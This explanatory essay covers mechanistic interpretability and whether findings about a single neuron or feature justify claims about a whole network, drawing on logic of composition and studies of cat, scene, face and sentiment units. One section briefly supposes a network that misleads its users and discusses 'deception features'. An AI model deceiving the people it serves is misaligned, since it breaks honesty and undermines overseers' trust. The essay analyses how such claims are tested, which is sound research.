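# What a Single Neuron or Feature Can Show About a Whole Neural Network

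## Neurons, features and the rule for passing from part to whole

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind image recognisers and chatbots, work internally. Researchers break a network into components, describe what they do, and try to explain the network's behaviour from those descriptions. They often find a single component that responds to a recognisable idea, such as the mood of a review, a lie in a story or the location of a target in a maze. It is then easy to conclude that the whole network understands mood, that it lies, or that it has a goal.

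Logicians have studied inferences from part to whole since Aristotle. The *fallacy of composition* is inferring without warrant that a whole has a property because its parts have it. The *fallacy of division* is inferring without warrant that the parts have a property because the whole has it. Many inferences between parts and wholes are good, but it can be hard to tell which. For neural networks, this takes some logic and some knowledge of what a researcher has measured when she reports "a deception feature".

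### The parts of a network and the tools for examining them

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.9, so it outputs 0. The neuron's output for a given input is called its *activation*. The weights are not chosen by a programmer but adjusted by a training algorithm over a large number of examples until the network's final output is mostly right.

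A *unit* is any component defined by the network's architecture, usually a single neuron. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, a unit can also be one channel of a layer. A channel is a single pattern-matcher applied at every position in the image, so its activation is a grid of numbers.

A *feature* is a direction in the network's activation space that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations for one input form a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight, and the feature is more active the further the point lies along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which every other neuron has a weight of zero.

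*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic-led study, sets out the two assumptions behind this picture, that a network's activations decompose into features a person can understand one at a time and that each feature corresponds to a direction. If features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer holds x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

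There is less agreement on what should count as a concept. Elhage and colleagues consider calling any function of the input a feature, but this would include oddities such as "cat plus car". They also consider restricting the word to properties that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network had found and chemists had not. Their working definition is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular.

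Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes true statements from false ones. She can measure a unit's *selectivity*, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class of input than to the other. She can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to sort true from false using the layer's activations. If the probe does well on new statements, the information is somewhere in the activations. With a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), she does not need to choose a concept in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researcher or a language model then examines the inputs that activate a given feature most and writes a *feature label*, a short description such as "false claims in dialogue".

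All of these methods only read the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations in the activations, not causal variables. To learn about causes, researchers have to intervene. In *ablation*, they remove a component or set its activation to zero, then observe what the network does worse or differently. In *steering*, they strengthen or suppress a feature during a run by adding some multiple of its direction to the layer's activations, then look for a change in the output.

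### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some artificial neurons each stand for one concept. Elhage and colleagues give the example of curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network. Many other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. Much early work nevertheless treated every neuron as if it stood for one concept, in keeping with what Sharkey and colleagues identify as the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which makes the single nerve cell the functional unit of the nervous system.

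The leading explanation is *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A case with three features and two units shows how it works. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a long list of feature strengths x into a shorter list and then to recover the original. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to compress it, multiplies by the transpose of W to expand it again, adds a bias and applies the ReLU:

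x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With three equally important and equally rare features and a layer of two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. If feature A lies along the first axis, at (1, 0), then feature B is at (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C is at (−0.5, −0.87). With the bias at zero, the sums are as follows.

| Features present at full strength | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered strengths of A, B, C |
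|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. It leaks into the other two at −0.5, but the ReLU sets these negative values to zero. When two features occur together, each comes back at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel, and the layer's values are the same as if none had occurred. Features of unequal strength are also recovered poorly. *Toy Models of Superposition Simplified by Hand*, a tutorial on the same set-up, uses strengths of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 as its example, which this triangle would return as 0, 0.4 and 0.1.

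The column for unit 1 shows that it responds to all three features. A reading of 0.5 from unit 1 could mean that feature A is present at half strength, or that A and B are both present at full strength. Telling these cases apart requires the readings from both units.

Whether training produces such an arrangement depends on the ReLU and on how often features occur together. For a network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the error as a sum of two terms. Each feature that the layer represents badly adds (1 − |W|²)², and each pair of overlapping directions adds the square of their overlap twice, once for each member of the pair. Leaving out feature C adds 1 to the error. Keeping all three features at full length makes the first term zero but the second six times 0.25, or 1.5, so the error is lower without C. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no error when only one feature is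 present, so the triangle has error only on inputs where features occur together. With five features of differing importance in two dimensions, the trained network kept only the two most important when features were common. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The two-dimensional layer in this example has no ReLU of its own, so the triangle could sit at any angle. Elhage and colleagues would not call this layer's axes neurons, because they keep that word for layers where something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the axes special. They also write that it is very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. If a two-dimensional layer stores two features at right angles to each other, each turned 45 degrees away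 from the axes, both units respond to both features, although the layer stores no more features than it has dimensions. With or without superposition, a single neuron is often the wrong part to look at. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons or layers, and SAEs are an attempt to find better parts.

### When a property passes between part and whole

Features may be better units than neurons, but they are still parts of a network. *The fallacies of composition and division*, by the Amsterdam argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, gives a rule for when the properties of parts carry over to the whole. It begins with two arguments from whole to part. "This chair is white, therefore its legs are white" is sound, but "This chair is heavy, therefore its lining is heavy" is not. Both have the same form once the missing steps are spelled out: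 the chair has the property, so all its parts have it; the legs (or the lining) are a part, so the legs (or the lining) have it. The last step is valid in both. The problem is the unstated premise that whatever is true of the chair is true of all its parts. The reverse premise, that whatever is true of all the parts is true of the chair, has the same problem. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden, but if all the parts are cheap, the chair may still be expensive, as chairs by the designer Rietveld are.

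Van Eemeren and Grootendorst draw two distinctions to separate the good cases from the bad. The first is between absolute and relative properties. A thing has or lacks an *absolute* property, such as being white, wooden or round, without comparison to anything else. A *relative* property involves a comparison, often with an unstated standard, as when a mouse is called big because it is big for a mouse. The second distinction concerns arrangement. Green peas make a green heap however they lie, so green is *structure-independent*. A jigsaw puzzle is rectangular because of how its pieces fit together, even if no piece is rectangular, so rectangular is *structure-dependent*. Edible is also structure-dependent, because edible ingredients become an edible meal only if the cook mixes them in the right way.

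Their rule is that a property passes between parts and whole only if it is both absolute and structure-independent.

| | Structure-independent | Structure-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | red, glass, wooden: passes | round, edible, poisonous: does not pass |
| Relative | heavy, small, light: does not pass | good, strong, poor: does not pass |

The table in the original is correct, but the sentence beneath it contains a misprint. It states that the three failing combinations "lead to transferable properties", which should read "non-transferable", since the same sentence goes on to call every argument of those kinds invalid.

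These inferences fail for different reasons. A plate of small peas need not hold a small quantity of peas, because "small" is judged by a different standard for a pile than for a pea. Likewise, a farm machine made entirely of light aluminium parts is not light compared with a photocopier. The standard for shapes doesn't change, but the result depends on how the parts are arranged, so four triangles can make a larger triangle or a rectangle. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt. World-class players may not make a world-class team, both because a team must meet different requirements and because the players must suit one another. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's example for division is a government that cannot make up its mind even though all its ministers are resolute, because they want different things.

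Neural networks are highly structured wholes. Shuffling the weights of a working network makes it useless, even though it still contains exactly the same numbers. The properties that do pass from part to whole are uninteresting. For example, if every weight is a 16-bit number, the network is made up of 16-bit numbers. Accuracy, honesty and dangerousness, like "good" and "strong", do not pass in this way.

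In *The Fallacy of Composition*, Gough and Daniel (2009) endorse the rule but also report two doubts from other philosophers. William Rowe held that no formal description can separate the fallacious arguments from the sound ones, because "all the parts are brown, so the chair is brown" has the same form as the bad examples. Trudy Govier went further and found even the argument about the brown object suspect. She thought it succeeds partly by luck, since the whole happens not to differ from its parts in any way that matters to colour, and the argument gives no reason to expect that. Her objection has merit, because one must already know something about how the whole works to classify a property as structure-independent. An investigator can use the rule to identify what to find out, but still has to investigate. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst partly concede this when they observe that the wording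 of "heavy" or "edible" doesn't show which kind of property it is, so one has to decide case by case.

The rule is also too simple because it treats inference from part to whole and from whole to part alike. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a property *expansive* if it passes from all the parts to the whole, according to *Composition*, an entry in the online catalogue Fallacy Files. Visibility is expansive, because a thing is visible if all its parts are. Invisibility is not, because the human body is visible but made of invisible cells. The same example shows that visibility does not pass from the whole to its parts. A claim about a network therefore needs to specify the direction of the inference as well as the property.

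### One unit is less than all the parts

The textbook argument starts from a premise about *all* the parts, and a finding about one neuron does not establish that premise. A layer may have thousands of neurons, and the researcher usually picked this one because it responded so well.

Edward Damer, whose textbook Gough and Daniel cite, distinguishes the two shortcomings. Inferring something about a whole class from one or a few instances is arguing from too little evidence. Composition is the mistake of assuming that a characteristic of the parts will also characterise the whole. An argument from one unit to a network can involve both mistakes, and correcting one does not correct the other. Surveying every unit in the layer would provide enough evidence about the units, but it would not show whether their characteristics carry over to the structure they form.

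Finocchiaro (2013), in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms*, doubts that "fallacy of composition" names a single error. He builds on Govier's observation that arguments from parts to wholes come in several logical types, each of which goes wrong in its own way. One such argument is "this unit responds to deceptive text, so this network is deceptive". As a deduction, it is invalid, because the premise can be true and the conclusion false. As an analogy, it treats the network as a large version of the unit, and it fails because the unit only responds to text, while the network also writes it. As a generalisation, it is hasty. If it is an inference to the best explanation, the network's deceptiveness is supposed to explain why such a unit exists, and this explanation has to be better than its rivals. One rival is that following a detective story, or predicting its next sentence, requires keeping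 track of who is lying.

This last reading is the most charitable to interpretability researchers and the most useful, because they can use experiments to choose between rival explanations. Experiments can fix an invalid deduction only if they supply the missing premise.

Finocchiaro also distinguishes the fallacy of composition from the confusion of what is true of things taken singly with what is true of them taken together. A bus uses more petrol than a car, but it does not follow that all buses together use more than all cars. He thinks treating this error as a kind of composition only causes confusion, whereas van Eemeren and Grootendorst count a nearly identical example, about the appetites of elephants and mice, as an ordinary case of the fallacy. The same error is easy to make with features. A feature that activates strongly but in only one sentence out of a million may contribute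 less to a network's overall behaviour than one that activates weakly everywhere.

Finocchiaro examines a definition that the economist Paul Samuelson took from logic books, in which the part-to-whole fallacy is claiming that what is true of a part is "on that account alone" true of the whole. This definition covers only arguments with no further premise about how the parts relate to one another, and an argument that includes such a premise may be a good one. Finocchiaro himself argues that part-to-whole arguments fail by oversimplifying, either in describing the parts or in adding them up.

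He finds a serious example in political science. Robert Michels argued in 1911 that even parties devoted to democracy fall under the rule of a few, and he drew the same conclusion about whole societies. Seymour Martin Lipset replied that a society can be democratic even if every organisation in it is an oligarchy, provided that its institutions stop any one group from exercising despotic power over the others. Lipset did not dispute Michels's findings about the parties, but he added the missing premise about how they relate to each other, which supported the opposite conclusion about society. Someone who knows what later layers do with a feature could likewise accept a finding about that feature and reject the conclusion drawn from it about the whole network.

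### Containing a representation and having the property

One conclusion about a whole network does follow from a single part. If a unit encodes deception, then the network contains something that encodes deception. This requires no generalisation and no assumption about the network's structure, because anything inside a part is also inside the whole.

"The network is deceptive", by contrast, is a *model-level claim*, a claim about what the whole network knows, wants or tends to do over a range of situations. It fails the transfer rule on two counts. "Deceptive" is relative, because applying the word requires a standard for how often a system must mislead people, and about what. It is also structure-dependent, because what the system does depends on how the rest of the network uses the representation. An email filter contains something that responds to fraud, but the filter doesn't defraud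 anyone. A language model with no representation of deception could hardly summarise *Othello* and would be poor at recognising a request for help with a swindle.

The phrase "deception feature" makes it easy to move from a claim about a part to a claim about the whole network, because it can mean at least three things. The feature may be active when the network processes text about deception, it may be active when the network itself is misleading somebody, or it may help cause the misleading output. A feature label usually rests only on the inputs that activate the feature most, which is evidence for the first meaning, but a reader can easily take the label in one of the other two senses.

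Even the modest conclusion depends on the premise that the unit encodes deception rather than the vocabulary of crime fiction. Establishing this requires testing the unit on deceptive text that lacks the vocabulary and on non-deceptive text that uses it. SAE features add a further difficulty, because a different SAE may decompose the same activations into different features. Some philosophers would object, before any testing, to applying psychological words such as "knows" to a part at all.

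Inferring from the whole to its parts is no safer. If a model misled its users, it doesn't follow that any unit in it encodes deception. The tendency may arise from many units, none of which has anything particular to do with lying, much as the cabinet's indecision arises from ministers who are each decisive.

### Three small circuits

Toy circuits are useful here because we can write down every part and see what a measurement on a single part would miss. A different measurement fails on each of the circuits below.

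In the *exclusive-or circuit*, units A and B each hold the result of a separate fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute this with two further ReLU neurons, as ReLU(A + B) − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1). Whether A is 0 or 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it also depends on B. So A alone carries no information about the output, and neither does B, although the two together determine it. A has no selectivity for the output, and a probe on A does no better than chance. Even a linear probe on both units gets at most three of the four cases right.

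Intervening on A works better, provided the researcher compares the outputs input by input. Setting A to 0 changes the output in half of all cases, those in which A was 1, but the average output stays at one half. Steering A to 1 reverses the output whenever A was 0 and also leaves the average unchanged. A researcher who compares only averages will therefore conclude that A does nothing. Even a full description of A and B would not determine what the circuit does. Rewiring the circuit so that it outputs 1 only when both are 1 changes its behavior, although A and B still carry the same two coin flips.

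The *disconnected detector* illustrates the opposite error. Imagine a unit with no outgoing connections that is always 1 when the input contains a false statement and always 0 otherwise. Its selectivity is perfect and a probe on it scores 100%, so the network contains a representation of falsehood. But removing the unit, or driving it to ten times its normal activation, changes no output on any input. A trained network would rarely have exact zeros on every outgoing connection, but a unit would have almost as little influence if its effects cancelled out in later layers or if those layers did not use its signal.

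The *duplicate-unit circuit* has two units that carry the same signal s, which is never negative, and an output equal to the larger of their values. Removing either unit leaves the output unchanged, because the other still carries s. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time and lists those whose removal changes the output will therefore omit both units, even though the output depends entirely on them.

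| Circuit | Reading one unit | Setting one unit to zero | Raising one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | shows nothing about the output | changes half the outputs, not their average | changes half the outputs, not their average |
| Disconnected detector | identifies falsehoods perfectly | no change | no change |
| Duplicate units | gives the output exactly | no change | output rises once the unit exceeds s |

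Ablation of single units can't distinguish the disconnected detector from a duplicate unit, because removing either one causes no visible loss. Steering a duplicate upward raises the output, while steering the detector upward does not. Removing both duplicates together also reveals the difference, because the output then falls to zero. The experimenter knows which pair to remove in a toy circuit, but in a real network she has to find the right set, and the number of possible sets roughly doubles with each unit she considers, reaching 1,023 for ten units.

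## Object-selective units in image networks

Unlike a toy circuit, which comes with a wiring diagram, a trained image network has thousands of units whose functions nobody knows in advance. Researchers therefore often start by looking for a unit that responds to something they can name. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reported the best-known example, a "cat neuron" in a network trained on stills from YouTube. The responses of this one unit are not enough to show that the network taught itself to recognise cats, or that it uses the cat neuron to recognise them.

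### The cat neuron

Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through internal layers. They used 10 million unlabelled images, each from a different video. The network had a billion adjustable connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

The researchers used labels only afterwards. To look for a face unit, they assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They tested each unit as a face classifier at 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counting an image as a face if the unit's activation passed the threshold. They kept each unit's best score and reported the highest-scoring unit in the network. They did the same for cat faces, using 28,409 images, of which 10,000 showed cats.

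| Classifier | Faces | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the same network before training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple image filters | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best unit of the trained network | 81.7% | 74.8% |

The cat neuron misclassifies about one image in four, on a test where always answering "no" would misclassify slightly more than one in three. The researchers also chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, which inflates the result because the best of very many units will look good partly by chance. Two controls suggest that this inflation is small. The same search through an untrained network with random weights found no unit with an accuracy above 66.0% for cats. When Le and colleagues removed the images with faces from the training set and trained again, the accuracy of the best face unit fell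 to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter.

So training did produce a unit whose activation carries information about cats. Le and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the concept of a cat face, which is a claim about the whole network. But the autoencoder outputs only a reconstructed image. The experimenters produced the answer "cat" themselves, using labelled pictures to choose a unit and a threshold. They also removed no unit, so the cat neuron could have had no effect on the output, like the disconnected detector in the toy circuits.

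To build a network that names objects, Le and colleagues put a classifier for each of 22,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on top of the highest layer and retrained all the weights. This network named the right category for 15.8% of images, compared with 13.6% for a network that started from random weights. The earlier training on unlabelled images had helped with recognition, but this result is about all the units together.

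### Matching units to regions of an image

Le and colleagues searched for a unit that matched a chosen concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reversed this by searching for the concept that best fits each unit. The method needs images in which people have marked the pixels that show a lamp, a wheel, wood, the colour red and so on.

The researchers first run the network on all the images and find the activation level that a given unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then stretch the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that level. Finally, they compare the marked region with the region labelled "lamp", using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

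IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Suppose the unit marks 100 pixels across the whole collection, 300 pixels show lamps, and 60 pixels are in both groups. Then 340 pixels are in at least one group, so the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues label each unit with its highest-scoring concept and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

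An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold, since two equally large regions reach it by sharing only about 8% of their area. But the method also limits how high some units can score. A unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every pixel it marks is correct. Bau and colleagues therefore had human raters check the labels against the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units they could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

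A label can also be wrong because the list of concepts lacks the right one. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used logical formulas built from several concepts as labels. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that joined bullrings with pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excluded football fields, scored 0.17, so the unit responded to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms.

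Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are a special place to look. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the activation space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation need not change what the network does. If f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, then a network that first undoes the rotation computes

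g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

because Qᵀ reverses Q. Two networks can thus give the same answer to every image although one has a lamp unit and the other has none. It follows that good recognition of places is no proof of object units inside, and that a count of object units is no measure of how well a network recognises places. Here the inference fails in both directions, from part to whole and from whole to part.

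The 80% drop shows that trained units match nameable concepts far better than random directions do, but some other set of directions might match them better still. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, which are directions chosen in order so that each accounts for as much of the remaining variation in the activations as possible. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network's function than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Dey and colleagues recommend dropping neurons as the basis for explaining networks like AlexNet. Their evidence comes only from a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and AlexNet is old and small by present standards.

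### Selectivity and importance

A high overlap score leaves open whether the network needs the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by comparing each unit's selectivity with the damage done by removing it. They adapted their selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

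Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. If the network relied mainly on its selective units, removing the most selective ones should raise the error most. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched and 0 would mean they were unrelated. In a convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units again did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

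Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depended on few units tended to do worse on new images. Of 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels withstood it less well than networks trained on true labels. They concluded that studying a network through its highly selective units may be misleading. They did not claim that all units matter equally, or that nothing predicts which ones matter.

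In other experiments too, selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), removing an object-selective unit slightly improved performance, while removing unselective units lowered it. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to training that rewards or penalises selectivity. They found selectivity neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports. That 2023 study also found that removing class-selective neurons did more harm early in training than later, so a unit may help a network to learn and matter less once it has learned.

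### Damage to one class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. The arithmetic supports this, since a network that can no longer recognize one of 365 equally common image classes loses at most 1/365 of overall accuracy, or 0.27 percentage points.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how disabling units affected each class separately. Their network, VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and runways. They set chosen units among the 512 in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and tested how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing scores 50% on this test and 0.27% on naming the right scene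 out of 365. The results for ski resorts were as follows.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognize ski resorts, but the right-hand column shows a loss of only 0.7 points. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern for the other scenes. When they removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so these figures don't have the selection problem of the cat neuron.

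The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just these four lowered accuracy to 64.0%. This is good evidence that the network uses its object units. The network identifies a ski resort from several things that also occur elsewhere, rather than with one dedicated unit, as the phrase "cat neuron" suggests. The 20 units also cannot recognise a ski resort by themselves, since they depend on twelve earlier convolutional layers for their input and on later layers to turn their output into a classification.

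The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A snow unit responds to snow in any scene, so it may be highly selective for snow but have only a modest selectivity index for ski resorts. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for whole classes and warned that their result might not apply to features. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest labels were those that mattered to many classes. A unit can therefore be easy to name and important without being selective for any one class.

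Prince, Alvarez and Konkle also found specialised units, as they report in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Their networks were trained without category labels but developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Disabling these units impaired recognition selectively, with different deficits for different groups of units. Again, the researchers saw the damage because they looked at separate kinds of recognition, and again they removed groups of units. Removing units one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as in the duplicate-unit circuit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together can do more damage than the two separate removals combined.

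Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates images, where they could switch units on as well as off. Removing 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Activating 20 door units added a door where a building had a window, but activating them in the sky or on a tree did not. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that place in the picture. In a generator of kitchens, one unit was usually active where the network generated a window, but some images contained windows even though the unit was inactive.

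### How exclusive a selective unit is

Gale, Bowers and colleagues raise a different objection, that common measures of selectivity overstate how exclusively a unit responds to the class that activates it most. Three invented units show how this can happen with the index that Morcos and colleagues used. The numbers under each class are mean activations.

| Unit | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Boats | Index |
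|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 6 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit P clearly prefers cats. Unit Q has the same index because the formula averages the other classes together, but it responds almost as strongly to dogs as to cats and would be better described as an animal unit. Unit R has a perfect index, even though its activation is 6 for only one cat picture in ten and 0 for every other picture, including the remaining cats.

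Accuracy scores can also make a unit look more selective than it is. One unit in the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues responds to aeroplanes, although the training labels never named them. A simple threshold on this unit separates ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other 998 classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its success rates on aeroplanes and on everything else. If both rates are 85.6% and all classes are equally common, 1,000 images would include about two of aeroplanes. On average, 1.7 of these would pass the threshold, along with about 144 images of other things, so only about one in 85 of the images that pass would show an aeroplane. That is much better than the one in 500 expected by chance, so the unit is informative, but calling it an "aeroplane detector" overstates its selectivity. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms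 but miss more aeroplanes.

### Face cells and face units

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains. Le and colleagues were inspired by the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds to one familiar person or thing. They cited recordings of human brain cells, often called concept cells, that seemed selective for particular people. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the history in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers first offered face cells and similar selective neurons as the answer to how the brain represents objects. Attention then shifted to population coding, the idea that many cells carry the information jointly. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read out what task an animal was doing after excluding the individually selective neurons from the analysis. Later experiments with lesions and electrical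 stimulation showed that face-selective cells do contribute to face perception, but this did not explain what computation the cells perform or how other regions use the result.

The resemblance between brains and networks has also encouraged the inference that a network with face units handles faces as people do. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested this inference on 35 trained networks in a preprint, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They used the sets of pictures that neuroscientists use to locate face-selective regions in the brain, and counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of five other categories. The trained networks reliably contained units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks met the same standard for all three categories.

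Dipani and Ratan Murty call the usual definition of selectivity "underconstrained" because it covers both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds slightly more to faces than to everything else. They therefore compared responses to each of 515 photographs. The brain's fusiform face area responded almost identically in different people, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correction for measurement noise. The correlation between the best network's face units and the brain was 0.32 lower. The network units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces.

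They then used network activations to predict the responses of these brain regions. Removing all the category-selective units hardly affected the predictions, while using only those units made them much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this preprint, together with Morcos, as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance for a task. But the removal experiment measured how well the activations predict brain responses, and a unit that doesn't improve those predictions could still help the network to recognise a face. A different standard set of pictures also picked out very different units in the same networks, which is a more direct problem for anyone who reports a face unit.

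## The sentiment neuron

Le and colleagues measured their cat neuron but never changed its value. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, OpenAI researchers Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported that one of the 4,096 units in a language network tracked whether a review was favourable, and that setting its value by hand changed the tone of what the network wrote. Four claims about this "sentiment neuron" are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that it carries the sentiment of a text, that no other units carry it, that the network uses the unit to predict text, and that the network understands sentiment.

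### Reading sentiment from one unit

The network's only task was to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually the next character. Radford and colleagues trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

It is a recurrent network, which reads one byte at a time and carries a memory forward. This type, a multiplicative LSTM (long short-term memory), stores one number for each unit, the cell state c, and updates it after every byte:

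c_new = f · c_old + i · u

Here u is new content, the gate f sets how much of the old value stays, and the gate i sets how much of u is added. Both gates are between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit has the value 0.8 after several kind sentences, and a harsh word produces u = −1 with f = 0.9 and i = 0.5. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.22, so the harsh word lowers the running score but leaves it positive. Each unit's gates and new content depend on the outputs of all the units at the previous step, so a signal in one unit can spread to the others.

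To test what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews and trained a linear probe on the 4,096 cell states after the last byte, with a penalty for using many units. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the probe used surprisingly few units and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all the units. An earlier system trained on labelled reviews had scored 91.87%.

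This is good evidence that the unit carries sentiment, and much stronger than the cat neuron's 74.8%. The result also held in a second training run. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained their own copy of the network and found a strongly predictive unit, although its sign was reversed, so high values meant an unfavourable review. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment may have settled on a single unit because the LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may lead the network to align what it stores with individual units.

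### Reading sentiment from the other units

Radford and colleagues took the 0.58-point gap between the two IMDB scores as a sign that almost all the network's sentiment information was in this one unit. But adding the other 4,095 units would also improve the score little if they carried the same information, as in the duplicate-unit circuit. Testing the other units without the sentiment neuron would show whether they do.

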